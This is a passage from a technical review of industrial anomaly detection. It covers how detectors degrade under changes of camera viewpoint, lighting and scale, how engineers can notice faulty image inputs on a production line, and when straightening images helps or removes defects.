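These results mix the effect of camera position with the effects of lighting and blur. If the software chose one or two kinds of change equally often, half of the images had a change of camera position, and many of those also had new lighting or blur. The loss also varied by collection, with PatchCore falling from 95.5% to 87.8% on BTAD, from 88.0% to 69.4% on VAD and from 91.4% to 65.9% on the Real-IAD products. The loss was largest on Real-IAD, whose defects were made in a laboratory, but three collections are too few to show that the kind of defect was the reason.

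### Aero-engine blades from a new angle

The same team tested the detectors on AeBAD, a dataset of aero-engine blade images whose creators physically changed the background, lighting and viewpoint. The losses here were much smaller, with PatchCore falling from 71.9% to 70.3% and reverse distillation from 80.7% to 77.0%.

Those figures average the three kinds of change, which hides most of the effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), who made the collection, report each kind separately in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*. They also introduced MMR, which learns to fill in hidden patches of good images.

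| AUROC (%) | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
| Reverse distillation | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| MMR | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 |

New lighting and backgrounds made little difference, and reverse distillation did better with them. The new viewpoint lowered PatchCore's score by 15 points, reverse distillation's by 10.5 and MMR's by 5.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute these drops mainly to false alarms, as the detectors marked undamaged areas of the blades as anomalous.

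The new camera positions mirror those in the training set, so the camera photographs the blade from the opposite side. This is a much larger change of viewpoint than a knocked camera would cause. However, the training images already showed blades at various angles and sizes, which may have made the detectors more tolerant of viewpoint changes than detectors trained on images from a line with one fixed camera.

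AeBAD also has videos of blades mounted on a disc, with four viewpoints in training and three others in the test. PatchCore scored 71.1%, 86.0% and 55.1% on the three test videos. No test video uses a training viewpoint, so these scores don't measure how much performance drops when the viewpoint changes. They also can't be used to rank the viewpoints, because the blades or their defects probably differ in difficulty too. PatchCore did better on the second video than on the first, even though the first has a view similar to one in training.

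### One change at a time

In *Robust AD*, Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) built the RobustAD dataset to separate such causes. They photographed metal parts, piles of packets and circuit boards under original conditions and again after one or two deliberate changes. The table shows AUROC in percent for PaDiM, which ties features to positions, and PatchCore, which compares features across all positions.

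| | Metal, PaDiM | Metal, PatchCore | Packets, PaDiM | Packets, PatchCore | Boards, PaDiM | Boards, PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 85.7 | 87.9 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Lighting | 96.3 | 96.6 | 65.7 | 95.9 | 10.4 | 73.9 |
| Shadows | – | – | 77.4 | 84.3 | 60.7 | 46.7 |
| Position | 63.3 | 89.5 | – | – | 40.9 | 67.2 |
| Rotation | 82.3 | 88.3 | – | – | 31.8 | 68.5 |
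| Position and rotation | – | – | 53.4 | 61.7 | – | – |
| Scale | 41.0 | 80.9 | 51.3 | 75.3 | – | – |
| Background | 68.8 | 79.2 | 47.7 | 51.2 | – | – |

(The background figures for metal average two backgrounds.)

The results on metal parts confirm the prediction from the worked example in the previous section. When the part moved, PaDiM lost 22 points and PatchCore lost none. Changing the scale alters the features as well as their positions, so it hurt both methods, but it hurt PaDiM far more.

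To sum up a detector's losses, Pemula and colleagues introduce a measure called Average Relative Drop. If A₀ is the score under the original conditions and Aᵢ the score under changed condition i, the published values match

drop = (1/n) Σ max(0, A₀ − Aᵢ)

where n is the number of changed conditions. Despite the name, the result is in points and not a share of the original score. An improvement counts as zero, so it cannot cancel a loss elsewhere. PatchCore on metal lost 7.0 points from scale and 13.1 and 4.4 from the two backgrounds. Dividing the total of 24.5 by six conditions gives 4.1. Its drop was 26.3 for packets and 28.7 for boards, while PaDiM's three drops were 17.4, 39.7 and 69.9. The measure is handy for choosing a detector, but it gives every condition equal weight, including ones that a particular factory will never meet.

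RobustAD is still an imperfect experiment. New lighting raised the score for metal parts by 9 to 11 points, perhaps because it made the defects easier to see. The team also could not photograph the same metal plates in every condition, so the two background tests used different plates.

The circuit board results call for the most caution. Under new lighting, PaDiM's AUROC was 10.4%, far below chance. This means that in about nine out of ten pairs of one good and one defective board, the good board had the higher anomaly score, so something other than the defects must separate the two groups. The team took the photographs in the morning, afternoon and evening, and a different mix of times for good and defective boards could cause this reversal. Some of the losses on boards may therefore reflect how the team took the photographs.

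### Geometry compared with lighting

PatchCore appears in all three tests that report lighting and geometry separately. The table gives the change in its AUROC, in points.

| | Lighting | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec LOCO, altered by software | 0 to −2.7 | −8.2 to −18.1 (scale) |
| AeBAD blades | −0.6 | −15.1 (viewpoint) |
| RobustAD metal parts | +8.7 | +1.5 (position), +0.4 (rotation), −7.0 (scale) |
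| RobustAD packets | −4.1, or −15.7 with shadows | −38.2 (position and rotation), −24.6 (scale) |
| RobustAD boards | −22.4, or −49.6 with shadows | −29.1 (position), −27.8 (rotation) |

In every row, at least one geometric change did more harm than a general change in lighting. This was not true of shadows, probably because a detector can mistake a shadow's edges for a defect. One weakness of the comparison is that nobody can say how much dimming is equivalent to a given shift or rotation. Still, PatchCore kept nearly all of its performance with only 40% of the light, but lost 8 points when the image shrank by 5%. An engineer who uses PatchCore should probably worry more about the camera mount than about an ageing lamp.

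This ordering does not hold for every detector. SALAD and PaDiM both had large losses from lighting alone.

### Low scores that do not measure a shift

Comparing a low score on a harder collection with a high score on MVTec AD doesn't isolate the effect of changed conditions, because the two datasets contain different products, defects and photographs. Some harder collections are often cited as evidence that detectors fail when conditions change, usually on the basis of this comparison.

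Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, built the M2AD dataset by photographing 999 objects from 12 directions under 10 lighting arrangements. Dinomaly, a recent detector, scored 81.3% on M2AD and 99.6% on MVTec AD. But the M2AD training set includes all 120 combinations of direction and lighting, so no viewpoint or lighting in the test is new. The 18-point gap reflects the difficulty of learning so much variety at once and the small size of some defects, which can be just 4 pixels in the resized image.

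In M2AD, Cao and colleagues trained separate networks on labelled defects and used them to check whether each defect was detectable in each picture. On average, only about 75% of the pictures of defects passed this check. This matters when a camera or lamp moves, because a scratch that is visible in one light can disappear in another, and a better detector cannot recover a defect that the camera did not record.

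Two datasets are named *RAD*. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a robot to photograph objects from many viewpoints. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) photographed a perforated metal work platform and tested whether detectors could find bolts, cable ties, sponges and tape left on it. They varied the viewpoint, lighting and sharpness, and many pictures combine two or three of these changes. PatchCore's average AUROC on these pictures was 97.5%, but this does not show how much the changes affect detection, because the published scores do not separate the conditions or include a steady camera for comparison. A forgotten sponge is also much easier to spot than a hairline crack.

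The heat maps, which show where a detector found something unusual, are more informative. Nearly all the detectors marked holes in the platform as anomalies when the holes were in different positions than in training, and bright spots caused more false marks. Blur lowered the anomaly scores of the foreign objects, so it is more likely to cause missed defects than false alarms.

MVTec AD 2 permits a fairer comparison because it shows eight kinds of object, each under at least four lighting conditions, and has two test sets that its makers keep hidden, one of which mixes the lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained INP-Former, another recent detector, and measured an image-level AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2. This 36-point drop is again between two different collections, so the hidden sets isolate the effect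 of lighting better. INP-Former's AU-PRO, a score for how well a detector outlines each defect, was 34.5% on the hidden set with ordinary lighting and 28.5% on the one with mixed lighting. A simpler version of the model, which summarises each image with one typical pattern instead of six, dropped from 37.1% to 34.0%.

The change in lighting therefore lowered INP-Former's score by 3 to 6 points, but most of its difficulty with MVTec AD 2 appeared even in ordinary light. Other detectors lose more. *SuperAD* (2025), a contest entry for the same dataset, reports that MSFlow's AU-PRO fell 51% between the two hidden sets.

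AU-PRO is calculated only up to a chosen false-positive rate, usually 30% for MVTec AD and 5% for MVTec AD 2, so two AU-PRO scores can measure different things. Liang and Osorio Rivera scored the same INP-Former predictions on the public images with both limits and got 54.9% at the 30% limit and 26.7% at the 5% limit. Readers who compare a published MVTec AD 2 score with an older MVTec AD score may mistake this difference for a loss of robustness.

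### Do software-made changes predict real ones?

The results so far are mixed on whether software-made or real changes cause larger losses. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, PatchCore lost 17 points to software-made changes and under 2 to the real changes in AeBAD. Pemula and colleagues found the opposite using the area under the precision-recall curve, another score on which 100% is perfect. PatchCore lost an average of 0.9 points when they altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise of MVTec AD images in software. On RobustAD's real changes, its average loss was 3.4 points for metal parts, 26.9 for boards and 34.8 for packets.

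Neither pair is a clean comparison, because the products and the severity of the changes also differ. But the two pairs are enough to rule out a simple conversion between results from the two kinds of test.

The detectors also ranked differently in the two tests. In the Valeo and Intel team's test, which used software-made changes, PatchCore ranked first and reverse distillation last. On AeBAD, which has real changes, MMR ranked first with 81.8%, reverse distillation second with 77.0% and PatchCore third with 70.3%. An engineer who chose a detector from the first test would have rejected reverse distillation, one of the better choices for AeBAD's blades.

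Simulated changes differ from real ones for several physical reasons. Multiplying every pixel by 0.4 dims the picture evenly, whereas a failing lamp also adds sensor noise and darkens some areas more than others. Software can shrink or tilt a flat picture, but moving the camera brings new surfaces into view, hides others and changes the reflections. Simulated changes can also be harsher than real ones. A random black shadow combined with a perspective distortion may never occur at a given station, and repeating the border pixels after a zoom-out creates streaks that no camera would record. Efe and Temizel therefore make no claim about real capture shifts.

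The objection is weaker for preprocessing mismatches. A forgotten crop or a wrong resize is a software change, so an engineer can reproduce it exactly on stored images. The 5% zoom-out closely resembles the effect of a slightly different crop, apart from the border.

### What the collections leave out

The people who built these collections made every change on purpose. None of the collections follows a working production line through an accident, such as a knocked camera or a software update that rotated the images. Researchers can therefore use them to measure the loss after a particular change, but not how often such changes happen in factories or how many good parts are scrapped. The orientation-tag fault that Hill traced was accidental, but it happened in a research project.

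The two software-made tests also don't cover full orientation errors. The Valeo and Intel team turned images by at most 5 degrees, and Efe and Temizel did not turn their test images at all. The closest measurement for a sideways image is still the loss of 21 to 39 points that Qiu and colleagues found with everyday photographs. An inspection detector trained on parts in a single orientation could lose more, or less if the part looks much the same in every orientation.

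## How can a faulty input be noticed during operation?

A sideways or miscoloured image raises no error message, so someone has to look for the fault. They can check the file and the software settings, rerun images with known results, test each image's orientation, and monitor the classifier's output scores.

### Checking the file and the settings

The cheapest checks compare each image, and the software that handles it, with values that engineers recorded when they approved the system.

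Software can easily check a frame's size, but it has to do so at every step. Checking only the final size would not reveal that the software had cropped the Bosch frame instead of squashing it. Before resizing, a size of 1024 × 1280 pixels instead of 1280 × 1024 reveals a quarter turn, but an upside-down or mirrored frame keeps its size and passes the check. Where cameras write an orientation tag, software can also flag any unusual value, though the tag alone doesn't show whether its value is correct.

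A range check catches some scaling mistakes immediately. After PyTorch's scaling, red values lie between −2.12 and 2.25, but they can reach 1,111 if the programmer forgets to convert pixels to the range 0 to 1 first. If a network expects values from −1 to 1 and receives values from 0 to 1, however, every value is still within the permitted range, so the check also has to confirm that some values fall below zero over a run of images.

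Colour order is harder to check because the array has no labels for its three channels. The picture needs to contain something of known colour, such as a red sticker on the fixture that holds the part.

Finally, software can record the versions of the decoder, resizer and network, and compute a checksum of the settings file. A checksum is a short code that changes if the file does. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft of European guidance on AI in drug manufacturing, would require manufacturers to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model's configuration. They would also have to assess any change to the model, the system or the process to decide whether to test the model again. The European Medicines Agency was still collecting expert evidence for the guidance in mid-2026.

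In a related method used by database engineers, rules specify that one column of a table determines another (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). On a production line, a camera's serial number could likewise determine the expected frame size and mirror setting.

### Replaying stored images

A settings check covers only the items on its list. Replay tests the whole software chain by running stored images whose correct results are known. An engineer keeps a few dozen camera files from the day the system passed its acceptance test, along with the prepared pixels and scores from that day. After every restart or software change, the station processes the files again. The new pixels and scores should match the stored ones exactly, or almost exactly if new hardware rounds differently.

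Qiu and colleagues built a more detailed version into ML-EXray, their tool for finding faults in models on phones and other small devices. It works in four steps:

1. A few lines of extra code make the app log the output of each preprocessing step and of the network.
2. A reference pipeline, which prepares images as the training code did, processes the same images on a workstation and keeps the same kind of log.
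3. The tool compares the accuracy of the two. If the device does worse, the tool compares the logs layer by layer.
4. Short tests called assertions look for particular causes, such as swapped colours, a wrong number range or a turned image.

For the comparison in step 3, let dᵢ be the difference between the device and the reference at output i of a layer with n outputs, and let e be the list of that layer's outputs. The normalised error is

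error = √((1/n) Σ dᵢ²) / (max e − min e)

If a layer outputs 0, 2, 4, 10 in the reference and 0, 3, 5, 10 on the device, the differences are 0, 1, 1, 0. Their root mean square is √(2/4), or about 0.71, which is 7% of the range of 10. The result would still be 7% if every output were a hundred times larger, so engineers can compare layers whose outputs differ greatly in scale.

The place where the error first jumps shows where to look for the fault. If the network's input already differs, the fault is in the preprocessing. In a MobileNetV2 that used 8-bit numbers, the input was fine but the error jumped at the second layer. Qiu and colleagues traced the jump to a bug in the fast code for one type of convolution. With slower reference code, the error stayed below 10% in every layer.

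If the two prepared images differ, the colour assertion swaps red and blue in the device's image and compares them again. If they now match, the fault is that the red and blue channels were swapped. An engineer can identify an orientation error in the same way, by trying the seven other combinations of quarter turns and mirroring.

Replaying saved images reveals a fault only if the fault would change those images. Swapped colours barely alter a picture of grey steel, and a plain washer looks the same upside down. It would be useful to include a photograph of a colour chart with an arrow and some fine lines. The files should also stay as the camera wrote them, because re-saving them can remove the orientation tag, and the replay would then not test how the system handles that tag.

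Logging uses few resources during operation. On two phones, it added at most 3 milliseconds per image, about 4 MB of memory and 0.41 KB of storage per image. Logging every layer took from 14 seconds to nearly two minutes, depending on the network, and produced files of 44 to 478 MB, but engineers only need to do this after a simpler comparison has failed.

Getting a correct reference is harder. Qiu and colleagues point out that app developers often have to write the reference pipeline themselves without knowing how the training code prepared its images. If developers make the same wrong assumption in the reference pipeline and the app, the logs match and the fault stays hidden. Comparing against stored results from the acceptance test can also miss a fault that was already present during the test.

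### Replaying physical parts

Replay starts from a stored file, so it cannot detect a bumped camera or a failing lamp. Drug manufacturers check for such faults with physical samples. Under the European rule for sterile medicines, quoted in the industry magazine PDA Letter, they should test automated inspection equipment with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during a batch.

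*Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, a guide to applying that rule, says that manufacturers typically run one test before the batch and one after it. The tests check the camera, lighting, cables, trigger signals and choice of recipe (the stored settings for a product). If both tests pass, the manufacturer can reasonably conclude that the system worked throughout, but if the second fails, every part inspected between them is in doubt.

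The guide advises against routinely interrupting a batch to run test samples, because staff could mix them up with product. It recommends an extra test after maintenance, a restart or a suspected drift in performance. It also warns that a neural network may respond to how someone made an artificial defect instead of to the defect it imitates.

### Networks that name the turn

When staff take photographs by hand, one may arrive sideways and the next upright. Occasional tests with stored images or samples would miss this, but an orientation classifier can check every photograph.

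To train a network to recognize how far a picture has been turned, engineers take upright pictures, rotate each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and label each copy with its rotation. The network has four outputs, z₁ to z₄, one for each rotation, which the software converts to probabilities: pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct rotation. Nobody has to label the pictures by hand, as long as the originals are upright.

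In *Why my photos look sideways or upside down?* (2017), a Samsung team made 180,000 training pictures from 45,000 photographs in this way. Their network identified the correct rotation for 95% of pictures in two test collections and 91% in two others. An earlier study that the team cites found that people are correct about 98% of the time.

The team also retested an older method with a reported accuracy of 92%. In its original test, 72% of the pictures were upright and none were upside down. When the three remaining orientations were about equally common, its accuracy fell to 65%. On a production line, nearly every picture is upright, so a program that always answered "upright" would be almost perfectly accurate. Engineers therefore need to measure separately how many turned pictures the check catches and how many upright ones it flags.

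More recently, Fogarty, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Twist and Compute*, reported 96.2% accuracy for an orientation classifier trained on 189,018 photographs and other images, each in four orientations. They placed it in front of a model that builds 3D shapes from single pictures. Rotating the pictures made the shapes match them less well for all three kinds of object tested, and correcting the rotation restored the match to nearly its original level. The classifier has 20.3 million parameters, far fewer than the 3D model's 2.8 billion but not many fewer than ResNet-50, so it would be a substantial addition to an inspection computer.

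A classifier that is 96% accurate, both overall and on upright pictures, would still wrongly flag about 40 of every 1,000 upright pictures. If the fault turns every picture, a station can reduce false warnings by waiting for, say, ten warnings in 20 pictures. But pictures of the same product resemble each other, so a network that misjudges one needle may well misjudge them all. Accuracy measured on varied photographs is therefore a poor guide, and the engineer has to test the classifier on the actual part.

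Other networks estimate any rotation angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, reports an average error of 3.76 degrees on 1,030 photographs. The estimate was within 10 degrees for 97.3% of them, and more than half of the remaining errors were close to 90 or 180 degrees.

Woehrer also found a problem with how researchers make training pictures. JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks, and rotating a decoded photograph rotates the grid too. Some networks learned to infer the angle from the grid. When Woehrer re-saved the test pictures, which added an upright grid, one network's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees. A tilted camera also saves a tilted scene with an upright grid, so a check trained this way could miss the fault it was meant to catch. Re-saving each training picture after rotation largely removed the problem.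 Quarter turns mostly avoid the problem because they map the grid onto itself.

### When the part looks the same after a turn

An orientation classifier cannot reliably identify the orientation of a symmetrical part because the training set contains the same picture with different labels. A plain rectangular plate, for example, looks identical after half a turn, so the labels "0 degrees" and "180 degrees" are each right half the time. The best the network can do is give each a probability of 50%. Its loss cannot fall below ln 2, or 0.69, and it identifies the correct orientation in only half the pictures. For a square plate, which looks the same after every quarter turn, it is right a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing.

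Only some rotations of a hexagonal nut are visible. The nut looks the same after every 60 degrees of rotation, so a half turn does not change its appearance, but a quarter turn looks like a 30-degree turn and is easy to recognise.

Published accuracies only partly reflect this difficulty. The Samsung team removed photographs with an ambiguous orientation from one of its test collections. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) notes that an earlier study of rotation angles also discarded test pictures without a well-defined orientation. A factory can't exclude such images if it has to inspect parts like washers, which have no clear orientation.

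A better design would report when the orientation is ambiguous. *CANIS* (2026) describes Orient Anything V2, a model that accounts for symmetry and predicts a distribution over possible orientations. General-purpose models can fail to report ambiguity. In one example from *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash chose a definite answer when the correct one was "Cannot be determined". The draft Annex 22 suggests that manufacturers consider an "undecided" result when a model's confidence is very low.

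A turned image of a symmetrical part can still cause trouble because the lighting, the background and any small stamp or notch turn with it. An asymmetrical mark on the fixture, such as a printed arrow in a corner of the camera's view, can reveal the problem. The arrow turns with the image but stays upright if only the part has turned, so simple software can distinguish the two cases. The mark would also show whether a metal nut that looks flipped is a real defect or a mirrored image. If software straightens parts before inspection, a sudden change in its correction angles is another warning sign.

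### Counting alarms

Some faults get past all these checks, such as a lamp that dims between two tests with physical samples. A change in the number of parts the detector labels anomalous may still reveal them.

Suppose the false alarm rate is normally 1%, and a new lamp raises every score by one standard deviation. In the bell-curve example from the section on false anomaly labels, the rate then rises to about 9%. If parts are independent, the chance of exactly k alarms among 100 good parts is

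P(k) = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the false alarm rate and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of 100. Adding up the terms gives the chance that a warning rule fires:

| Warning after | Rate 1% (normal) | Rate 3.4% | Rate 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more alarms in 100 | 1.8% | 44% | 98% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 25% | 95% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | 13% | 90% |

With the middle rule, a station that inspects 10,000 parts a day would get a needless warning about once every three days. Raising the limit to six alarms reduces this to about once every 19 days, and the rule still catches the large change 90% of the time. Smaller changes take longer to find. At a rate of 3.4%, the middle rule has a 25% chance of giving a warning in each group of 100 parts, so it takes ten groups to reach a 95% chance of at least one warning.

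Some parts are defective, so the normal alarm rate has to come from the line's own records. Using only the calculated false alarm rate would produce too many warnings.

### Monitoring scores and images

Averaging the scores, unlike counting alarms, takes into account how far each score lies from the threshold. If the scores of good parts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.3/√100, or 0.03. A lamp that adds 0.15 to every score then moves the average by five standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The same change raises the false alarm rate to 3.4%, at which the five-alarm rule fired only a quarter of the time.

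The average also reveals a fall in scores, which can mean that blur is hiding defects. Alarm counts are nearly useless for detecting such a fall, because at a normal alarm rate of 1%, 37% of groups of 100 good parts contain no alarms even when the input is fine.

Engineers can also compare whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test calculates the share of each set of scores that lies below it, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. In the bell-curve example with a mean of 2.0, a rise of 0.3 puts the largest gap at a score of 2.15, with 69% of the old scores and 31% of the new ones below it. The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed.

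In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues applied such tests to 6,131 photographs from a car maker's press shop. They simulated six camera and lighting faults and compared the classifier's output probabilities before and after. The test detected blur with 50 pictures but needed 600 to detect overexposure. If the station photographs one part every ten seconds, 600 pictures take an hour and 40 minutes, and it would inspect all those parts using overexposed pictures before anyone knew. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also reports that changes in satellite pictures are generally easier to detect with larger groups of pictures.

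Jin and colleagues declared a change whenever the p-value was below 5%. A factory that applied this limit to every batch would get a false warning for about one batch in 20, so routine monitoring needs a stricter limit.

A low p-value is also a poor measure of how much a change harms the detector. Barberena, Saiz and Barandiaran, in *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection Through MMD-Based Domain Adaptation* (2025), simulated four changes to pictures of metal surfaces. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.03 both for altered brightness and for added dust particles. Their defect detector's score, out of 100, fell from 84.2 to 81.2 with the altered brightness but to 45.6 with the particles, a drop about 13 times as large.

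Slow changes are the hardest to monitor. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) notes that lighting, tools, sensors, materials and the appearance of good parts all change gradually in a factory. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends refreshing the detector's reference images on a schedule. But if the monitoring baseline is updated with them, a lamp that fades a little each week may never trigger a warning. Keeping a fixed baseline alongside the updated one would reveal the total change. Barberena and colleagues also warn that their methods may work less well on gradual changes, which they did not test.

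### An input fault or a run of bad parts?

A damaged press tool can cause the same rise in alarms as a damaged lamp. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this by running their tests on a batch of only defective parts. Every test reported a change, as it did for pictures from a new type of camera. The team left distinguishing harmful changes and their causes to future work.

The two kinds of replay can distinguish most causes. While the suspect parts wait, the station processes its stored images, and then an operator sends through a few parts known to be good.

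| Stored images | Known good parts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Results changed | Scores usually change too | Software or settings |
| Results unchanged | Scores changed | Camera, lens, lamp or fixture |
| Results unchanged | Scores normal | The new parts themselves |

In the last case, someone still has to look at the flagged images, because a new batch of steel may be slightly shinier without being defective. Looking also helps in the other two cases, because a sideways or washed-out picture is obvious to a person, which is how Hill found the orientation-tag fault. Marks that appear in the same place on every image are a less reliable clue, because they can come from dirt on the lens or from a damaged tool that marks every part.

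The inspector should also look at some passed images, since a fault that lowers defect scores lets defective parts pass. Letting inspectors overrule the machine on individual parts is riskier. *Automated Visual Inspection*, an article on false rejects in drug manufacturing, warns that inspectors may pass defective items, and that the US regulator could see such rechecks as "testing-into-compliance".

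Finding the cause matters because different causes need different remedies. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* lists investigation, repair of the data pipeline and retraining as responses to a drift warning. Mascha (2023) describes an inspection system that collects images in a buffer and checks whether they have drifted. If they have, recalibration or repair follows. Retraining on images from a line with swapped colours would teach the model the mistake, and the system would fail again when someone corrected the software.

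### Choosing between the checks

| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and settings | New sizes, tags, number ranges and versions | Upside-down raw frames, moved cameras | Keeping the approved values up to date |
| Stored images | Software changes that alter pixels or scores | Camera and lighting faults | Seconds to minutes after each change |
| Physical samples | Software, camera and lighting faults | Faults that come and go between tests | Interrupting the line, possible mix-ups |
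| Orientation classifier | Single turned images | Turns of symmetrical parts | Training and running a second network |
| Scores and alarms | Unforeseen changes that move the scores | The cause, and some slow changes | Tens to hundreds of parts before a warning |

For a station with one fixed camera, replaying stored images after every software change is probably the most worthwhile check, with score monitoring to catch faults in the camera and lighting. An orientation classifier is more useful where people photograph parts by hand, provided the parts have a recognisable right way up.

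## Should images be straightened before classification, and when is orientation the defect?

If an image is turned by 90 or 180 degrees, software can undo the error exactly, because every pixel moves to a new place. A part that lies a few degrees askew is harder to correct, because the software has to measure the angle and shift in each image and then calculate new pixel values. This process is called alignment or registration. Alignment helps most when good parts can lie at any angle. When a part has to sit in one orientation, alignment can remove the defect that the station is supposed to find.

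### Measuring the angle and the shift

Alignment software usually compares each image with a reference photograph of a good part, in four steps:

1. It finds distinctive points in both images, such as the corners of printed letters, and pairs the points whose surroundings look alike. ORB, a common method, describes each point's surroundings with a short code that changes little when the image turns.
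2. It estimates the transformation that carries the reference points to their partners, leaving out pairs that don't fit.
3. It applies the reverse transformation and calculates the pixels of the straightened image, which is called resampling.
4. It crops the result to the area that the detector inspects.

Suppose the software has paired four points, with positions given in pixels as (column, row).

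| Point | Reference | New image |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (20, 5) |
| B | (10, 0) | (28, 11) |
| C | (0, 5) | (17, 9) |
| D | (10, 5) | (30, 2) |

A rotation by the angle θ followed by a shift of (s, t) moves the point (x, y) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ + s, x sin θ + y cos θ + t)

Two pairs are enough to find the three unknowns. Point A starts at (0, 0), so the shift is (20, 5). B is 10 columns from A in the reference, but 8 columns and 6 rows from A in the new image. The distance is 10 in both, so the part's size hasn't changed, and the angle is arctan(6/8), or about 37 degrees. The formula then puts C at (17, 9), exactly where the software found it. It puts D at (25, 15), which is 14 pixels from the point the software matched to it, so the software probably matched D to something else, such as a reflection.

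The wrong pair isn't known in advance, so the usual method, RANSAC, calculates a transformation from each of many small random sets of pairs and counts how many of the other pairs fit it. Starting from A and D would give a turn of 43 degrees in the opposite direction, and neither B nor C would fit. RANSAC keeps the largest consistent group, here A, B and C, and the software recalculates the transformation from that group.

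Resampling blurs the image slightly. The formula maps pixel (1, 0) of the straightened image to position (20.8, 5.6) in the new image, which lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation gives those pixels weights of 8%, 32%, 12% and 48%. A speck that is 160 levels brighter than the steel and covers only the pixel with the largest weight brightens pixel (1, 0) by just 77 levels. The blur also changes the features of good parts, so the reference images should go through the same alignment as the images on the line. Rotating and resizing in a single step avoids blurring the image twice.

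### Where alignment fails

A smooth steel needle has few distinctive points for the software to match. A screw thread has many points, but they all look alike, so the software can match every point one turn too far along and the matches will still be consistent with each other.

Lighting can also interfere with point matching. Seok and Kang (2025), in *HomographyAD*, which describes a detector developed at Hyundai, write that the technique performs poorly because it is sensitive to conditions such as illumination. But Bundscherer, Schmitt and Bocklet (2024), in *Machine Learning in Industrial Quality Control of Glass Bottle Prints*, found that reflections on the glass had little effect on point matching with ORB. Their bottles carried printed lettering, which has many sharp corners, so the result may not extend to plain parts.

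Straightening can also hide defects if the transformation has too much freedom. A rotation with a shift has three adjustable numbers. An affine transformation has six and can also stretch, slant or mirror the image, while a homography has eight and can also imitate a change of perspective. An affine transformation could mirror a metal nut that is wrong side up so that it looks correct, or stretch a part that is too short. Engineers should therefore allow only the changes that the camera or a correctly placed part can cause.

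Schönfeld and colleagues point out that alignment algorithms typically turn the whole image, but in pictures of several loose parts, such as the capsules in VisA, each part needs its own correction. Software would have to cut out the parts first and align them separately. The researchers also question how often factories need software to correct large shifts of single parts, since a company that can photograph parts one by one may be able to centre them mechanically.

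Finally, the pixels that the software uses to fill the blank corners of a rotated image can affect the anomaly score. In a square frame, these corners take up 7% of the area after a 10-degree rotation and 17% after a 45-degree rotation.

Seok and Kang measured the effect of alignment on the four MVTec AD categories they considered misaligned: screws, hazelnuts, metal nuts and grids. They trained a network to estimate each image's rotation relative to a template, straightened the images and filled the corners with a mirrored copy of the picture. For comparison, they made another version with extra rotations, shifts and size changes. Both versions included training and test images.

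| Image-level AUROC (%) | Extra disorder | Original images | Straightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 64.8 | 67.8 | 72.3 |
| PaDiM | 89.7 | 92.9 | 94.9 |
| PatchCore | 94.8 | 97.6 | 96.9 |

Straightening helped SPADE and PaDiM but slightly hurt PatchCore. Seok and Kang attribute this to the filled corners, which contain mirrored pieces of the part. PatchCore compares patches from all positions, so it scores these pieces just like the real part. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by filling the corners another way.

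Straightening can also hurt a classifier. Bundscherer and colleagues used 166 bottle images, half of them showing unacceptable prints. Classifiers that used measurements of how far each print differed from a reference print were 18% less accurate on average without alignment. But alignment lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks that classified the picture directly by 5% on average, or about seven or eight images. The team could not tell whether this was due to alignment in general or the ORB method they used. The best network, VGG-11, reached 87% without alignment, and the best comparison-based classifier reached 84% with it.

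### Networks that learn to straighten

A spatial transformer is a network module that replaces point matching. A small localisation network predicts the angle, or the six numbers of an affine transformation, from the image. The module then uses this prediction to resample the image and passes it on. Training adjusts the localisation network together with the rest of the model, so nobody has to label the angles.

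*Focus Your Distribution* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used this idea in a detector called FYD. During training, FYD's first module rotates randomly paired images of good parts and learns to make the images in each pair resemble each other pixel by pixel. Without being given a correct direction, it learned to turn the MVTec AD screws to point roughly straight up. Further modules inside the network then adjust the feature maps.

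With all the alignment modules, FYD's AUROC for screws rose from 74.2% to 89.7%, and its average over the 15 categories rose from 94.3% to 97.3%. In a second comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the average without alignment was 95.7%, so the overall benefit may be nearer two points than three. Scores for carpet and tile, which are flat textures, were slightly lower with alignment.

Schönfeld and colleagues consider FYD safer than an off-the-shelf alignment algorithm, which straightens every part whether or not its slant is a defect. FYD learns the typical alignment from the good images. If those are all upright, its first module is unlikely to learn to rotate anything, so a crooked part may stay crooked, but the module's behaviour at angles absent from training is unpredictable.

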